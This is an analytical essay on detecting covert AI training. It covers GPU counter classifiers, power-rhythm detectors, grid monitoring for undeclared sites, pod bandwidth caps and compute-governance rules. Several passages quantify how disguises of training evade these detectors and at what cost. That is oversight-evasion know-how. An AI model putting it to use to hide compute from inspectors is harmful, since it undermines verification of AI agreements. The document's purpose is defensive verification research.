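In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari read nine counters on each GPU once a second. The counters measure how busy the processor and memory are, how much memory is in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data sent and received over PCIe, the connection between a GPU and the rest of its server. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, of which 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work, such as physics simulation, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining.

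The classifier cuts each recording into windows, usually of 30 seconds, and describes each window with 166 numbers, such as the average power, how much it varies and whether it repeats. A random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees, then classifies the window as training or not. It was right 98.2% of the time. Behaviour over time matters because other workloads can look like training in a snapshot. On one GPU model, 101 of 286 non-training configurations did about as much calculation per byte of memory traffic as training does.

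Rahman and Tajdari also disguised training in 20 ways. For each disguise, they trained the classifier on the other disguises and tested it on the one it hadn't seen. Average accuracy was 95.2% for disguises designed without knowledge of the classifier, and 92.2% when they included disguises that exploited its inner workings.

Four of the 20 disguises spread the training over several GPUs, and some of these made the exchanges between GPUs less frequent or less regular. This is the closest anyone has come to testing weak synchronization on real hardware. A classifier that had not been trained on any disguised examples detected between 72% and 100% of these multi-GPU workloads. After it was trained on the other disguises, it detected at least 99.6%.

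The paper attributes part of this success to traffic patterns on NVLink, the direct link between GPUs in a server. But none of the nine counters measures NVLink, so the classifier can't have read that traffic directly. It may have detected communication indirectly, for example from a drop in power while GPUs wait for data. This is mildly encouraging for detecting low-communication training, because a detector that doesn't rely on traffic measurements should lose less accuracy when traffic falls.

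The result should carry over fairly well to DiLoCo with one server per worker, the layout used by OpenDiLoCo and INTELLECT-1. Between outer steps, each server runs an ordinary eight-GPU training job, so most 30-second windows would contain no outer exchange. This is a deduction, because nobody ran the classifier on DiLoCo. All the tests also used single servers with at most eight GPUs, so they provide no evidence about synchronization between servers.

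### The rhythm in a building's power

A power meter outside a data centre can cover thousands of chips. In ordinary training, the chips draw more power while they compute than while they exchange gradients, so the building's power rises and falls with each step. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether an inspector could detect this rhythm. They had no measurements from a real facility, so they simulated the power of a data centre with one dominant job and eight small training jobs in the background. The dominant job was either training, at 0.5 to 1.5 steps per second, or inference.

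The main difficulty is that the rhythm drifts, because a hot or faulty component can slow every step for minutes or hours. The detector therefore follows the rhythm as it moves. It cuts a five-minute recording into 36 overlapping frames, calculates how strongly each frequency is present in each frame, and looks for the best slowly changing path through the results:

V = (1/J) max [ Σⱼ L(kⱼ, j) − Σⱼ |kⱼ − kⱼ₋₁| ]

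Here J is the number of frames, and kⱼ is the frequency chosen in frame j, counted in units of 1/16 Hz. L is the natural logarithm of the ratio of that frequency's strength to the frame's median. The last term subtracts one point for each unit of change in frequency. A training rhythm 20 times as strong as the median gives about 3 points per frame, so the score is still about 2 even if the rhythm moves by one unit in every frame. An example of inference scored 0.73, below the alarm threshold of about 0.9, because no single path stays on a strong frequency for long.

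With the threshold set for a 1% false-alarm rate, this method detected at least 96% of training recordings at every level of drift. A standard test for one fixed frequency detected 98% with no drift, 59% with a little drift, and 23% with more.

The meter also needs to take at least two readings per second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one-second averages, detection fell to 32%. One-second averages are enough for Alibaba's monitor because steps there last about 30 seconds. The power detector did not search frequencies that low, though an inspector could extend its range by using longer recordings.

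The main results of Kimpson and colleagues exclude training without synchronous steps, but an appendix includes one simulated load labelled asynchronous, whose rhythm both drifts and slips. Three decision rules that combined several measurements caught 47%, 59% and 100% of these recordings at a 1% false-alarm rate. These rates vary too much to support a general claim about asynchronous training. The simulation also made the timing of a single run irregular, whereas in asynchronous local SGD each worker follows its own timing, which may stay regular.

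The same three rules classified five non-training loads as training in at least 97% of recordings. These loads included inference with regularly timed requests and the slow oscillation of a chip's own power controller. The method detects a rhythm, which other work can also have. It is unclear how often real inference has such a rhythm, because the simulated inference follows published descriptions of serving systems and has not been checked against measured power.

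Under DiLoCo, the chips inside a large worker still synchronize at every step, so a meter that covers one worker should record the usual rhythm. Different workers' rhythms no longer line up, so they partly cancel in the reading of a meter that covers several workers. Eight equal workers in perfect step would produce a swing eight times as large as one worker's, but with unrelated timing the combined swing is typically only about √8, or 2.8, times as large. An inspector might then need a meter for each part of the building. This could happen without any attempt to hide, for example if a developer used Decoupled DiLoCo to cope with failing chips.

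### Signals that need no exchange between workers

Even a training worker that never contacted another worker would have to run a forward pass, a backward pass that takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, and an optimizer update for every batch. Inference needs only the forward pass, so training uses about three times as much energy per token. Total energy use can't identify training, however, because an inference service that processed three times as many tokens would use about as much.

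The optimizer update is more distinctive because the GPU's power dips briefly. The GPU reads the gradient, the parameters and the optimizer's running averages from memory, does a little arithmetic on each value, and writes the results back, so it spends most of the update waiting for memory. In DiLoCo, every inner step ends with such an update, no matter how many steps the workers take between synchronizations (H) or how much they compress their exchanges.

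In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) tested a detector on a single Nvidia H200 GPU. They clamped a current probe around the GPU's power cables and took 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 open language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. A two-stage random forest separated training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy on models it had not seen. Always guessing the most common class would have scored 55%. Synchronization between GPUs cannot have contributed to this accuracy, because there was only one GPU.

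The probe took about ten million readings per second. Accuracy was still about 95% with 1/256 as many readings, because nearly all of the useful signal lies at low frequencies.

However, the recordings were cleaner than real use. Each contained a single kind of work in a continuous loop, every training recording included at least one complete optimizer update, and the inference recordings covered only the processing of prompts, not the writing of answers. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* tested two of Gargiulo and Kulp's published classifiers on new recordings from the same model of GPU. One labelled all of the prompt processing as training. The other mislabelled only 2.4% of it, but completely missed a run in which training shared the GPU with inference. High accuracy on unseen models evidently doesn't guarantee high accuracy on new recordings.

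That study therefore addresses the easier question of whether a GPU is doing the work its operator has declared. The inspector records the declared work in advance, fits a model of how that work normally looks, and raises an alarm when the current departs from the model. The detector needs no examples of training. On one GPU running a small language model, it flagged at least 99.9% of windows that contained hidden training. It also found all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference on the test day, with a median delay of three seconds.

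The detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the GPU was idle for all except 29 minutes of that time. It raised no false alarms during those 29 minutes of inference. With so little data, the true rate during inference could still be as high as 6.3 per hour, the upper end of the 95% confidence range.

The approach also depends heavily on the recordings of declared work. When the study left idle time out of them, the monitor was in alarm for almost all of the idle time on the test day. With recordings from one day, the monitor flagged 29% of the same kind of inference on other days. A recording contaminated by training is more dangerous, because the monitor can then fail to raise an alarm during training. Inspectors would have to control the recording themselves and regularly test the monitor on work they know to be training. Even then, an alarm would indicate only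 that work was undeclared, not that it was training, since the monitor was also in alarm nearly all the time during undeclared non-AI work.

### False alarms when training is rare

Training made up 62% of Rahman and Tajdari's laboratory runs. On a cloud where customers have promised not to train, it might make up 1% or much less, so a larger share of alarms would be false even if the detector's error rates stayed the same.

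Their classifier recognized 98.90% of training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of everything else. Suppose a provider checks 10,000 jobs, 100 of which are hidden training:

| | Hidden training | Other work |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 100 | 9,900 |
| Flagged as training | 99 | 303 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 9,597 |

If 100 of 10,000 jobs are hidden training, only 99 of the classifier's 402 alarms, or 25%, are correct, compared with about 97% in the study. If one job in 1,000 is hidden training, the share falls to 3%. Accuracy is a poor measure here because, in the first case, the classifier gets 97% of jobs right, while a detector that never raised an alarm would get 99% right and find no hidden training.

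Whether 402 alarms are too many depends on how each one is checked. If the provider can just ask the customer a question, the classifier has usefully narrowed 10,000 jobs to 402 and missed only one of the 100 that matter. If each alarm means sending inspectors into a building, the classifier is close to useless. A second check with the same error rates and independent mistakes would reduce the false alarms from 303 to nine. But the mistakes are unlikely to be independent, because the same heavy, regular inference could cause false alarms in several detectors. The 3.06% false-alarm rate is also uncertain, because the tests didn't include inference that served many users at once.

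Continuous monitoring creates another problem. A detector with a 1% false-alarm rate per five-minute window would raise about three false alarms a day at every facility, because a day has 288 such windows. Kimpson and colleagues solve this by adding up evidence across windows. For each window, they calculate p, which is roughly the share of 5,000 training-free windows that scored at least as high. They convert it to

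e = 1/(2√p)

and multiply the results from successive windows. A window with p = 0.25 leaves the product unchanged. One with p = 0.01 multiplies it by five, and one with p = 1 halves it. The monitor raises an alarm when the product exceeds 1,000.

Without training, e averages at most 1, so if the windows are independent, the product has at most a 1-in-1,000 chance of exceeding 1,000, however long the inspector watches. In 2,000 simulated days without training, there were three false alarms. With training, two extreme windows in a row can push the product past 1,000, since the smallest possible p gives an e of about 35. The guarantee is weaker in a real building, where an unusual load unrelated to training could raise the score in many windows.

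The same approach might suit DiLoCo traffic, where each exchange between workers is weak evidence but a run produces many of them. At H = 500 and two-second steps, the inspector could combine about 86 exchanges a day. To calculate p, the inspector would need a good sample of traffic from other workloads, and no public one seems to exist.

### What disguise costs

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) was pessimistic about monitoring simple measures such as power and bandwidth. It judged that many such methods would be easy to fool, for example by making training 20% slower, and that the relevant actors could afford this. Experiments have since put numbers on some of the costs. The table gives the extra compute or running time for the same amount of useful training, along with how much the detector still caught:

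| Test | Extra compute or time | Still detected |
|---|---|---|
| Kimpson and colleagues, best disguise | 93% | 27% of five-minute windows; 87% of runs within a day |
| Kimpson and colleagues, a related disguise | 267% | 45% of windows; all runs within six hours |
| Kimpson and colleagues, a disguise that slows training | 159% | 76% of windows |
| Gargiulo and Kulp, three disguises | 39–128% | At least 99% of recordings |
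| Gargiulo and Kulp, hardest disguise | 51–226% | 48–88% of recordings; at least 98% with an added rule |

Gargiulo and Kulp report that their disguises reduced training speed by 28% to 69%, which the table converts to extra time. All of these disguises slowed training by more than 20%, and most failed to evade detection. The disguise that was hardest for their detector to catch and the one that reduced detection to 43% in Rahman and Tajdari's study both suit light fine-tuning better than training a model from scratch.

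The pessimistic view was partly right, though, because how much a disguise slows training depends on the detector it has to evade. One disguise hid 88% of windows from tests that look for a fixed frequency, without slowing training. The best disguise in the table left 13% of the simulated runs undetected after a day. For nearly all of these, the evidence wasn't growing, so watching for longer would not have helped.

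The 93% is a rough estimate for a frontier run. It comes from a model with 30 million parameters trained on 400 million tokens, and it fell to 81% when Kimpson and colleagues tuned the training settings for the disguise. A government that badly wanted a model might accept using nearly twice the compute. Developers could also find disguises that need less compute than those tested, or combine several. Some operators may smooth their power draw for ordinary reasons, to protect the grid. The simulations didn't test equipment that flattens power draw completely.

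Still, these penalties are much larger than the penalty for synchronizing rarely. With four workers and 10 billion parameters, DiLoCo needed the equivalent of roughly 6% to 9% more compute. It greatly reduces the traffic between workers but has little effect on the power and activity of the chips inside each one. Low-communication training can therefore hide the network evidence between sites with little extra compute, but the published experiments give no indication that it can do the same for the other evidence.

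All of these detectors need measurements the operator can't falsify. Rahman and Tajdari's results hold only if hardware protects the chip counters from tampering. The inspector's own current probe or power meter avoids that problem, but somebody has to install and guard it. None of these detectors helps with a site the inspector doesn't know about.

### Looking for undeclared sites from the grid

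Distributed training makes unknown sites a bigger concern, since a developer could replace one conspicuous data centre with many small ones. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, studies whether electricity records could reveal such sites. The smallest site in the study has the computing power of 16 Nvidia H100s, which draw about 26 kilowatts with cooling, as much as 20 American homes. The servers used for Covenant-72B were about this size. Parshall rates one server with eight B200s as slightly more powerful than 16 H100s, though it draws only about 18 kilowatts because its chips are more efficient.

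The search uses average load and load factor (average load divided by peak load). Most businesses close at night and have a load factor of around 0.5, while a training site runs around the clock. Among 796 measured buildings with an average load above 50 kilowatts, only six had a typical load factor above 0.9. Neither quantity depends on H, compression or the order in which workers exchange updates. Methods that overlap communication with computation might make a site stand out more, because its chips pause less often.

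The Canadian utility BC Hydro has done a similar search for illegal cannabis farms, which Parshall estimates drew 20 to 40 kilowatts each. It compared readings from its power lines with those from customer meters, and cut electricity theft by over 80%.

A site behind the meter of a much larger business is harder to find, and Parshall assumes that only a physical inspection would reveal it. About 235,000 American sites could hide a 16-chip worker in this way. If k of N possible sites contain hidden workers and inspectors visit n at random, the chance of finding at least one is approximately

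1 − (1 − n/N)^k

A run of 10²⁶ operations, finished within two years, would need about 131 such workers. Inspecting 2,649 sites a year, or 5,298 in total, would give a 95% chance of finding at least one. A run of 10²⁵ operations needs only 13 workers, so the same chance would take about 24,000 inspections a year. Spreading a run across more workers thus gives inspectors more chances to find one. These figures assume that inspectors detect a worker whenever they inspect the building that houses it. Finding one worker doesn't immediately reveal the others.

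Load alone can't distinguish training from inference, or from a cryptocurrency mine. The step rhythm might help, so Parshall added the recorded power of real training jobs to real recordings from local grids. Depending on the wiring, a detector found a 16-chip job in every hour at the meter of a single building, or mostly lost it among other loads. False alarms were usually near the target of one a day, but in a few tests they were 7 to 13 times as frequent, because the background had changed since calibration. (Parshall says that AI wrote the appendices, which contain these tests.)

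The jobs were ordinary synchronous training on one to four servers, not DiLoCo. In one job, which trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on a single eight-GPU server, power draw swung by about 4 kilowatts at every step. Evidently, a worker small enough to keep its frequent exchanges off the network can still have strong, regular fluctuations in its power draw. Plain DiLoCo's pauses for outer exchanges might add a slower fluctuation, but no one has yet measured that at a power meter.

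## What policy analysts conclude

Recognizing training on a known cluster is a different problem from finding an undeclared cluster. Policy papers on low-communication training often treat both as one question of "detectability", although network traffic matters mostly for the first. Most of these papers also base their conclusions on published training methods rather than tests of detectors, so those conclusions need to be checked against the measurements.

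### One developer or many contributors

In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) distinguish two kinds of training that policy debates tend to confuse. In *distributed* training, one developer trains a model across several distant sites, usually because no single site has enough power. Their examples include OpenAI's GPT-4.5. In *decentralised* training, many parties pool their hardware without a central organisation in charge. They put INTELLECT-1 in this group, but add that no project has yet become fully decentralised.

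When a developer trains across several large sites, a cloud provider or an inspector could still find ordinary training traffic inside each site. The company that operates the fibre between the sites could record the exchanges between workers. In a decentralised run, a contributor may have only one server, and its internet provider carries only that contributor's updates, so an observer would need records from many providers or from a shared hub, such as the cloud storage used for Covenant-72B.

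However, a project that recruits strangers can hardly be secret. Kryś and colleagues worry more about control, because when a run has no coordinator, there is nobody a government could order to stop it.

The analysts also discuss *compute structuring*, in which a developer splits a run among several cloud providers to avoid oversight. They suggest that how much data a group of chips exchanges, and with which addresses, might reveal this, but only if providers share information. That fits the calculations for DiLoCo, where each provider would have a record of only one worker's exchanges. The analysts call masking these patterns "likely possible" but don't test it. Their example, INTELLECT-1, exchanged updates rarely but at fairly regular intervals, so it is not evidence of successful masking.

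### Can training look like other work?

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a taxonomy of 20 ways to govern AI models in use, claims that low-communication algorithms can make each site's computing and bandwidth profile "indistinguishable from non-AI workloads". The outside source it cites for this, Kryś and colleagues, says only that such training is harder to detect.

The bandwidth half of the claim is plausible for average traffic between small workers. In the running example, a SparseLoCo worker averages 0.09 Gb/s, which many ordinary businesses could match. A classifier might still pick out the worker's repeated, nearly equal updates. The claim is wrong inside a large worker, because the ordinary training traffic remains.

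The computing half conflicts with the tests in which classifiers recognized training from chip counters or, in Gargiulo and Kulp's work, from a GPU's power supply. Those signals don't depend on exchanges between workers.

An earlier paper, Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026), is more cautious. It rates workload classification as ready for use where the operator cooperates, citing 95% accuracy across ten model architectures, but it found no systematic tests against operators who disguise their work. The June telemetry study and Gargiulo and Kulp's September study have begun to provide such tests, although only in laboratories.

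### Chips, power and construction

The AI news site Transformer reported a more relaxed view in March 2025. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz call the fears overstated, since only about a dozen companies own data centers that could supply enough computing power for a frontier model. Most of the article's arguments concern finding that computing power, not recognizing its traffic:

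| Argument | What it concerns | Comparison with the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies know who rents many chips, and could share records | Known sites, partly through network traffic | Providers can reconstruct ordinary jobs, but nobody has tested linking workers across providers |
| Governments can follow chip purchases | Finding computing power | Rare or compressed exchanges make no difference |
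| Data centers are too big to hide | Finding a site | Convincing for large sites, less so for single servers |
| Connecting sites requires visible fibre construction | Finding a site | Low-communication training needs far less capacity |

Later developments have weakened the fibre argument most. It applies to companies that want to synchronize distant sites at every training step, and the article cites Microsoft's fibre deals, worth more than $10 billion. But Google has since trained a model across four regions without reserving extra bandwidth.

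The article also quotes Ege Erdil of Epoch AI, who considered it almost impossible to train a frontier model on a network of ordinary computers. Nothing since has refuted this. Even Covenant-72B ran on data-center GPUs and used a small fraction of a frontier run's compute.

In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute study, Rahman (2026) concludes that a developer could exceed every existing or proposed limit on training compute by using clusters that are each too small to require monitoring. The conclusion comes from a simulator based on experiments with at most 16 workers and 16 billion parameters, far fewer than in the largest simulated runs. Rahman adds that the extra cost makes this approach unattractive today, though stricter rules could change that.

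The paper rates six countermeasures by how well they would work against companies or other private groups, and against states:

| Countermeasure | Against non-state actors | Against states | Burden on others | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caps on internet bandwidth | High | Low | Extreme | No |
| Traffic monitoring by internet providers | Very low | Very low | Medium | No |
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low | Yes |
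| Whistleblower programs | High | Low | Very low | Yes |
| Reporting threshold for memory | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |

These ratings are Rahman's judgments, not measured detection rates. The poor rating for traffic monitoring applies to internet providers searching for small workers among all their other customers, not to a cloud provider monitoring the switches inside a large cluster.

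Existing proposals define a reportable cluster by its computing speed alone, a gap the memory threshold is meant to fill. Because a DiLoCo worker must hold the whole model, a limit on memory also limits the model's size. Rahman proposes a threshold of 1,280 GB, enough to train about 80 billion parameters at 16 bytes each. To train a larger model while staying below the threshold, a developer would have to split it across several workers, which would need to exchange intermediate results during every step. This could bring back some of the frequent traffic between sites that DiLoCo removes.

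### Limiting bandwidth between groups of chips

Inspectors could also restrict traffic instead of trying to interpret it. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart propose dividing a monitored data center into "pods" of perhaps 128 chips. Chips could communicate at full speed within a pod, but each pod could exchange only about 1 megabit per second (Mb/s) with the outside. A pod answering text prompts exchanges little more than text, while one taking part in data-parallel training must exchange updates as large as the model.

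Their illustrative calculation uses Llama 3.1 405B, with a pod of 128 H100s holding one copy of the model:

| Use of the pod | Data in one direction | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data parallelism | About 810 GB every 6.2 seconds | About 1,050,000 Mb/s |
| Low-communication training | 8.1 GB every 620 seconds | About 105 Mb/s |
| Processing text prompts | 40,000 tokens per second, at 17 bits each | 0.68 Mb/s |

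Ordinary training needs about 1.5 million times as much bandwidth as inference. Scher and Thiergart assume that pods synchronize a hundredth as often and compress their updates 100-fold, which reduces the gap to a factor of about 150. A limit of 1 Mb/s would still allow inference but would slow this kind of training roughly 100-fold.

The analysts treat low-communication training as a weakness of their own proposal because it cuts the safety margin by a factor of 10,000. Better methods could cut it further, so the limit would need regular revision. They still think the gap is unlikely to close completely.

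The published runs support that view. Covenant-72B synchronized every 30 steps and compressed its updates about 73-fold, which together reduced communication by a factor of about 2,200, well short of the assumed 10,000. Even if the interval in the calculation rose from 100 steps to 500, training would need 21 times the permitted rate. Splitting the model across pods wouldn't help much. If each token requires 5,000 values of 16 bits to pass between pods, a 1 Mb/s link carries 12.5 tokens per second. With 100-fold compression it would carry 1,250, about 2,000 times slower than Llama's actual training.

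According to Ansari's hardware paper, a US Commerce Department request for comment raised the idea of restricting chips to less than 1 gigabyte per second (8 Gb/s) outside an authorized pod. A limit that loose would not prevent communication-efficient training. In Google's simulations, Streaming DiLoCo needed only 5.2 Gb/s for a model with 100 billion parameters, even without compression.

The strict limit has practical drawbacks. At 1 Mb/s, loading the Llama model would take about 75 days, so the equipment would need a high-speed mode for occasional use, perhaps once every 48 hours. Cameras and inspectors would have to check the switch position and look for hidden connections. Services that generate images or video might need more bandwidth than the limit allows. The proposal also covers only known data centers, whereas the caps that Rahman rejects would apply to internet connections generally.

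Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and learns from the graded attempts, is a harder problem for both bandwidth limits and classifiers. Kryś and colleagues note that it can involve 1,000 forward passes for every backward pass. Most of the machines can therefore run inference and send back only text and scores, although they would need an updated copy of the model from time to time. A detector that looks for backward passes and optimizer updates would correctly label such a machine as running inference, even though its work contributes to training. Transformer names reinforcement learning as the development most likely to weaken its reassuring conclusion.

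### Adding other evidence to network records

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* cites Seferis and Fist (2025), who argue that providers can detect a training run split among them if they can classify the work on each host. Providers could first identify the hosts that are training and then check which of those exchange data. The laboratory results support the first step, but the second has not been tested.

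Classification would at least make the network search much smaller. A set of 10,000 jobs has about 50 million possible pairs, but if a classifier flags 402 jobs, as in the earlier example, only about 81,000 pairs remain. The network records could also help remove false alarms, because a job flagged by mistake is unlikely to exchange model-sized updates with another flagged job.

Providers already hold some of the necessary records. Ansari's hardware paper lists chip-hours, network layout, power draw and bandwidth use, and describes a proposal by Egan and Heim to warn when a customer's chip-hours approach a threshold. Such a warning would not require access to the customer's code or data. But each provider's records cover only its own machines, so they leave out developers who own their chips.

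In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues propose a broader system for checking compliance with rules on the use of thousands of chips over several months. It has six layers: security features in the chips, network taps, sensors for quantities such as power, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Each layer should eventually be able to verify compliance independently, so that the system still works if one fails.

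In this design, the operator declares its work and the inspector checks whether the tapped data matches the declaration, so the inspector doesn't need to recognize every kind of training from its traffic. Power sensors help establish whether the declared work accounts for all the computing that took place. Synchronizing rarely doesn't get around this check, because the operator must account for a worker's chips at all times, even when they send nothing to other sites.

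Each kind of evidence requires someone to give up some privacy or trust some equipment:

| Evidence | What it adds to network records | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-hour records | How much computing each customer used | Providers must share customer information |
| Chip counters | Whether each chip is likely to be training | Hardware must prevent the operator from changing the readings |
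| Power sensors | A check that doesn't read code or data | Inspectors must install and protect the sensors |
| Network taps | A comparison with the declared work | Both sides must trust the taps and the computers that analyze the data |
| Staff reports | Clues to undeclared sites | Whistleblowers need protection, and accomplices may stay silent |

Taps are especially sensitive because the data passing between chips can expose trade secrets, including the model itself. Under the six-layer proposal, small clusters that both sides can secure would analyze this data confidentially. Neither those clusters nor suitable taps are ready. According to the paper, operators will probably be able to get around the technical layers until research makes substantial progress. Whistleblower programs and interviews could start much sooner.

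O'Gara and colleagues suggest using encrypted connections to verify which chips belong to a cluster. This would identify the stable set of machines directly, without inferring it from flow records. With DiLoCo, however, workers can exchange updates over an ordinary network, so the system might verify each one as a separate cluster.

For undeclared sites, these proposals rely mainly on tracking chips. Scher and Thiergart prefer this to searching for data centers, partly because low-communication training lets many sites act as one data center. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty based on the same idea. The treaty would allow clusters with more computing power than 16 H100s only in monitored facilities, where inspectors would initially have continuing physical access. Governments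 would locate existing chips through sales records, mandatory reports, power monitoring, inspections and intelligence. Network traffic could help determine what known chips are doing, but it plays little part in finding them.

### What current rules rely on

As of September 2026, none of the European, American or British rules that Ansari compares relied on traffic classification. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. US Executive Order 14110 required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, but the government revoked it in January 2025. The UK's approach is voluntary. In an April survey that leaves out China, Ansari found that all three relied on developers to report their own compute, with no independent technical check. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, also uses a compute threshold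 of 10²⁶ operations.

The revoked US order came closest to using network evidence. It covered clusters that could perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second and had network connections faster than 100 Gb/s. Rahman gives the speed as 300 Gb/s, citing the order and a proposed rule to implement it. Both figures refer to network capacity rather than actual traffic. Sites connected at 2 to 5 Gb/s, as in Google's run, would have counted as separate clusters even while they trained one model.
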